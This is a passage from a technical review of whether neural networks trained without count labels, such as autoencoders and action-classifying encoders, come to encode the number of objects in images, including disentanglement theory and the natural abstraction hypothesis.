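The two "same" pictures together total a + b + c + d, as do the two "different" pictures, so no threshold can separate the two pairs. Mirror symmetry raises the same difficulty because it depends on whether matching places have the same contents, not on what either place contains.

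If a linear readout of a code could detect these relations, the encoder must have combined information from both places, but not necessarily by comparing shapes. If the squares are larger than the circles, pictures with one of each have an intermediate amount of white, and a unit that responds most to that amount would detect "different" without comparing anything. Random weights can produce such units, as they do for number, so an untrained network is also an essential baseline here.

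| Quantity | Model | Readout | Baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gloss | PixelVAE (Storrs and colleagues) | Linear | Compressed pixels and texture measurements; no untrained network in the main comparison | Readable and used in generating images, but follows highlights |
| Lighting and bump height | PixelVAE (Storrs and colleagues) | Linear | Network trained with gloss labels | Readable, and more so than with gloss labels |
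| Foreground | Stable Diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | Linear, at each location | Random weights; no position baseline | Readable and used; captions may have helped |
| Depth | Stable Diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | Linear, at each location | Random weights; no position baseline | Readable and used; captions may have helped |
| Depth | Autoencoder inside Stable Diffusion (Chen and colleagues) | Linear, at each location | No untrained autoencoder | Barely readable |
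| Depth | Masked autoencoder (Danier and colleagues) | Linear, at each location | Other pretrained networks; no untrained network | Weak compared with most other pretrained networks |
| Depth | Image classifier (Sanghavi) | Linear, at each location | Random weights | Modest gain from training, which used labels |
| Size of equal objects | Deep belief network (Testolin and colleagues) | Linear | Same network after one training pass | Improves with training; does not test averaging |
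| Average orientation, variability, symmetry, same or different | – | – | – | Open |

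## Why would learning to reconstruct images produce a readable count?

Zorzi and Testolin expect training to make the count readable, even though redrawing a picture requires the position and size of every object but not the total number. They argue that number is a hidden factor that explains much of the variation between pictures of sets of objects, so a network that learns an efficient description of the pictures should encode number.

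The argument is easiest to check when the encoder and decoder compute only weighted sums. Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, note that the best such autoencoder keeps the principal components of its input. If its code is a single number, that number gives the input's position along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Whether it tracks the number of objects depends on what the input is and how the pictures were chosen.

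### A bank of edge detectors

Take a strip of pixels in which 1 is black, 0 is white, and each unbroken run of black pixels is an object:

0 1 1 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 1 0

A detector sits between each pair of neighbouring pixels, subtracts the left pixel from the right one, and outputs zero if the result is negative:

dᵢ = max(0, xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ).

Each detector responds only at the left end of an object, so three respond here, one for each object. Widening the objects would change the number of black pixels but not the number of detectors that respond. Without the cut-off at zero, the right end of every object would contribute −1 and the total would always be zero.

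In two dimensions, the total also needs a correction for object size, which the 2012 network made using total area.

Dividing the picture into ten equal regions and adding up the detectors in each gives ten local counts. If the N objects land independently at random, the variance is Var(N)/10 along the direction that weights all ten regions equally, and the average of N divided by 10 along every direction perpendicular to it. Count is therefore the main direction of variation only if the variance of N is larger than its average.

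| Counts in the training pictures | Variance along the count direction | Variance along each other direction | Share of all variation due to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 50, equally common | 20.8 | 2.55 | 48% |
| 1 to 56, with frequency proportional to 1/N^2.8 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 20% |
| 24 to 27, equally common | 0.13 | 2.55 | 0.5% |
| Always 25 | 0 | 2.5 | 0% |

A one-number linear code of the ten regions would record the count if counts were spread evenly from 1 to 50. If counts ranged only from 24 to 27, the code would instead record something about the layout, such as whether more objects are on the left or right.

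The second row approximates the pictures that Testolin and colleagues derived from annotated photographs. Count still has the largest variance, but only about twice that of any other direction, compared with eight times in the first row. This is consistent with their finding that networks trained on these pictures were less sensitive to number, although the sizes and positions of the objects also differed from those in the original training set.

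D'Amato and colleagues used the even spread from 1 to 50, which strongly favours learning count but also helps in interpreting the errors. Some theories explain people's greater precision with small numbers partly by how often small numbers occur. Every count was equally common in these pictures, yet the network's estimates were more precise for small sets, so unequal frequencies can't explain the network's greater precision.

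### Where the edge detectors come from

The example assumes that the network already has detectors. This is a modest assumption because, as Park and colleagues point out, unsupervised learning commonly produces centre-surround detectors whatever the images show. A network can therefore learn the first step towards a count from pictures that have nothing to do with number.

Paul and colleagues suggest that training may also help with the correction for size. In both dot displays and natural images, the strength of the wave patterns is roughly inversely proportional to their spatial frequency. They argue that this regularity is why object size has only a weak effect on total Fourier power, and propose that training a network to encode such images builds the regularity into its connections. They did not train any networks to test this.

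Once the detectors make a count readable, later layers may preserve it without any training. Zorzi and Testolin connect their random second layer to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss theorem, which states that enough random weighted sums approximately preserve the distances between points. If pictures with different counts are far apart in the first layer, they tend to stay far apart after a random projection. They caution that nobody has worked out how this reasoning extends to number. If it does, it explains much of the readable count without reconstruction training beyond the first layer.

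### What is the count worth to a decoder?

In the example, the code has to preserve the detectors' output. The same was true of the second layer of the 2012 network, which learned to reproduce the first layer's activity. D'Amato and colleagues' variational autoencoder had to reproduce pixels instead, so the argument for it is different.

The squares cover about 10,000 of the 65,536 pixels in every picture, or 15%. Suppose a decoder received only the count. Since the squares can land almost anywhere, its best prediction for a typical pixel would be a 15% chance of black, whether the picture had five squares or fifty. Receiving the count would therefore barely reduce the reconstruction error. The count could help only when combined with information about where the squares are.

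A model that predicts pixels one after another could make better use of the count than this autoencoder, whose decoder outputs all the pixels at once and whose loss adds up their errors separately. For example, after a run of ten black pixels, the next pixel is more likely to be black if the picture contains a few large squares than if it contains many small ones.

The readable count is therefore probably a by-product of encoding the layout. To place the squares, the encoder has to detect their edges. If the code pools these edge signals over parts of the picture, a weighted sum of the pooled signals can approximate the count. Measuring how readable the count is in each layer of the encoder, before and after training, would test this explanation.

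### The rotation argument

D'Amato and colleagues also describe count as disentangled from object size and spacing in their high-capacity network. In a disentangled code, changing one underlying factor of the picture changes only one part of the code. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that images alone cannot single out such a code. A simple case shows why:

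1. Suppose two independent factors generate every picture: z₁ sets the number of objects and z₂ sets their size. Each follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
2. Rotate the axes by 45° to get two new factors, y₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and y₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2. Each now mixes number with size.
3. The new factors are also independent, and they follow the same bell curves.
4. A decoder that undoes the rotation and then draws as before produces exactly the same pictures, equally often.
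5. Training uses only the pictures, so nothing in them favours z₁ and z₂ over y₁ and y₂.

The theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are infinitely many ways to remix them so that every new factor depends on every old one but the overall distribution stays the same.

A linear readout works equally well after such a rotation, because its weights can rotate to match. The rotation argument therefore weakens claims that a particular unit or axis represents number, but not the claim that the count is readable.

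Other remixings can make the count unreadable to a linear formula. One example treats each picture as a point (z₁, z₂) and moves every point more than 1.83 units from the centre to the opposite side. This affects only about 19% of the pictures, can be undone exactly, and leaves the distribution unchanged because the bell curves are symmetrical. Yet the best linear readout of the new code does no better than guessing the same number for every picture, because the outer points now cancel the contribution of the inner ones. The distribution of the pictures therefore doesn't guarantee a linearly readable count either.

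Real networks are unlikely to learn such a code. Two nearly identical pictures on either side of the boundary would have opposite codes, and a variational autoencoder that drew a random code near the boundary would often redraw the wrong picture. Locatello and colleagues call a network's tendency to learn some codes rather than others an inductive bias. They accept that unsupervised learning may separate factors in practice, but only if the model's biases suit the structure of the data. An explanation of the readable count therefore has to include the architecture and training method as well as the pictures.

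The theorem also assumes that the factors are independent. In the pictures that D'Amato and colleagues used, average object size falls as the count rises, so the theorem does not apply directly. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for dependent factors.

They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. The random starting weights and the training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Their images varied in properties such as shape, size and viewpoint, but not in the number of objects. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about claims about how count and size are arranged in a single trained network.

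They also found no evidence that later tasks could be learned from fewer labelled examples when the code was more disentangled. Evidently, a code doesn't have to be disentangled to be useful for a readout.

### Does reconstruction learn the wrong things first?

Balestriero and LeCun object that reconstruction favours the features that account for most of the variance in the pixels, whereas the features needed to recognise objects account for little of it. To test this, they split photographs from TinyImagenet, a set of small images sorted into categories, into their principal components. A classifier trained on just the leading components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, classified 45% of new images correctly. A classifier trained on just the last components, which held 20% of the variance, classified 55% correctly.

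They also tracked which image components autoencoders reproduced as training went on. The leading components appeared first, and the rest followed exponentially more slowly. They attribute this to the steep fall in variance from one component of natural images to the next. They suggest that the slow learning of later components is why masked autoencoders keep improving at recognition long after their reconstructions look good.

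In another experiment, they trained pairs of autoencoders that were identical except that one also received category labels. Both reached the same reconstruction error, on training images and on new ones, but the labels made the code far better for recognition. At a given reconstruction error, accuracy on ten categories ranged from 50% to almost 90%. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee a readable code for object categories, just as it doesn't for count.

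The evidence about recognition applies less directly to dots. Balestriero and LeCun found that features learned for reconstruction also worked well for classification when images had no background, even if the code had only a fifth as many numbers as the image. The features worked less well with realistic backgrounds, finer categories and higher resolution. Dot pictures have no background, but D'Amato and colleagues used a code far smaller than a fifth of the picture's size.

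The order of learning could still affect when count becomes readable. The leading components of images of scattered squares are broad patches of light and dark, and a network that had learned only these would blur small neighbouring squares together. When total area is constant, the images with the most squares have the smallest ones, so count should become readable later than coarser properties. The 144 deep belief networks described earlier fit this prediction, since their readouts followed total perimeter most closely after one training pass and count after 200. But that experiment did not measure which components the networks had learned at each stage.

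Changing the reconstruction task can alter what a network learns, though Balestriero and LeCun proved that adding random Gaussian noise to the input of a linear autoencoder makes no difference to later classification. Hiding parts of the image, called masking, can help with some images. It improved the agreement between reconstruction and classification for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For images of Arabic digits, where agreement was already good, masking was harmful unless the hidden patches were single pixels. Dot pictures are more like the digits than the photographs, so masking may not help with count.

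### Learning from put, take and shake

Reconstruction penalises a network for losing an object's position, but Kondapaneni and Perona used a task that allows a network to ignore position. They imagined a child who can put a small object in a bowl, take one out, or shake the bowl to move its contents. Their network received pictures from before and after the action and had to classify the action.

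Each picture showed up to three squares on a plain background. In the harder version, the squares varied from 10 to 30 pixels in width and from about 10% to 100% in contrast. The same encoder reduced each picture in a pair to a code of two numbers, and a small classifier compared the two codes.

The encoder can solve this task simply by placing each picture on a line at a distance proportional to its count. "Put" then always moves the picture's position one step forwards, "take" moves it one step back, and "shake" doesn't move it. The network learned something close to this. It named the action with less than 1% error for up to three objects, and pictures of up to 30 objects lay along a line, almost in order of count. The line also appeared when the researchers let the encoder describe each picture with up to 256 numbers instead of two.

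The distance between pictures of no objects and one object served as the unit for converting positions into estimates. The estimates were typically within 10–15% of the true count, with a slight tendency to be too low. The classifier that had shaped the code was much worse at naming the action beyond three objects, so the code extended to larger numbers better than the classifier did. A clustering algorithm that received no labels also found a separate group for each count from zero to about six.

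The count could have come from a simpler measurement, so Kondapaneni and Perona checked three: average brightness, the area of the envelope around the objects (their convex hull), and the number of pixels that differed from the background. They generated 150 pictures for each count and had the network compare reference pictures of 3, 9, 16 and 24 objects with pictures of slightly more or fewer. They then held both counts constant and plotted accuracy against each measurement. If the network relied on brightness, for example, it should make more mistakes when the picture with more objects was dimmer.

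There was no large, consistent effect. A few of the plotted lines sloped slightly, some in the opposite direction from what we would expect if the network relied on the measurement. In one example, the convex hull of 18 objects was 27% smaller than that of 14 or 16 objects, but the network's estimates for 14, 16 and 18 objects were still in the right order: 13.2, 15.3 and 16.4. When the 18 objects covered 29% less area than the 16, the estimates were 13.2, 14.4 and 15.6.

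Total perimeter, which they did not check, is a more serious rival explanation. If widths are spread evenly between 10 and 30 pixels, the total area of 16 squares typically varies by about 13% from picture to picture, but their total perimeter varies by only 7%. A network that measured perimeter could therefore compare 16 with 18 objects fairly well, even when the picture with more objects had less total area. Differences in contrast would make this harder if the network's response to an edge depended on the edge's contrast.

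Unlike an autoencoder, this network is trained with labels. Kondapaneni and Perona describe the training as supervised, with the labels coming from the child's own motor system instead of a teacher. Nobody gives the network a count, but the labels specify exactly how the count changes. Every sequence starts with an empty scene, so adding 1 for each "put" and subtracting 1 for each "take" gives the number of objects at any point. The network also starts with three fixed layers from an AlexNet trained to classify photographs using category labels.

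The researchers compare their method to contrastive learning, since "shake" links two pictures that should have similar codes and the other actions link pictures that should have different ones. Unlike ordinary contrastive training, their task doesn't specify how far apart the codes should be, so their spacing along a line is evidence of what the network learned. But unlike reconstruction, the task rewarded the network for registering changes in number and ignoring rearrangement.

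### Do different learners converge on count?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has proposed a general reason to expect different learners to discover the same quantities. *Natural Abstractions* summarises his natural abstraction hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. An abstraction here is a short summary of a system that contains what matters for predicting things far away from it. For example, the temperature, pressure and volume of a container of gas are usually enough to predict how it affects its surroundings, without knowing the position of each molecule. The hypothesis also includes the claim that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use.

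Count looks like a good candidate. In the example with ten regions and counts spread evenly from 1 to 50, the local counts in any two regions have a correlation of 0.42, regardless of distance, only because both depend on the total number of objects, N. If every picture has 25 objects, the correlation becomes slightly negative, because each object in one region leaves fewer for the others. When objects of equal size are placed at random, the only information one region gives about a distant one is essentially their number and size.

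Several kinds of learner develop similar responses to number. Deep belief networks and the variational autoencoder both have units whose activity rises or falls steadily with the count, and the network trained on actions orders pictures along a line. Zorzi and Testolin also describe a simulation by Hope, Stoianov and Zorzi in which 200 artificial foragers evolved to collect food on a grid. The foragers' neural networks changed only through mutation and the mixing of parents' genomes, yet they developed the same kind of units.

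This is weak support for the hypothesis, because in each case the designers made number important. The autoencoders learned from pictures generated by choosing a random count and scattering that many objects. The actions changed the number of objects by one. The foragers received each amount of food as a matching number of active input units, so they didn't have to separate number from size. Even then, some foragers collected food at a fairly high rate without learning to compare amounts, perhaps by making faster decisions. Untrained networks also contain units that respond to number, so some of the similarity may come from architecture rather than learning.

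In most of the experiments, the researchers also decided in advance to look for count. A better test of convergence would train several kinds of learner on the same varied images, use no labels to find the summaries their codes share, and only then check whether count is one of them. Count should vary widely in some sets of images, while in others lighting, texture or viewpoint should vary much more than count. If count is a shared summary only for the first kind of set, its prominence in the existing experiments comes mainly from the choice of images.

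Even that result would not refute Wentworth's hypothesis, which allows learners to ignore abstractions that are useless in their surroundings. People on a tropical island may have no concept of snow, and representing the number of objects would not help a network whose training pictures all show 25. Testing the hypothesis on count would require specifying in advance which collections of images make number useful to learn.
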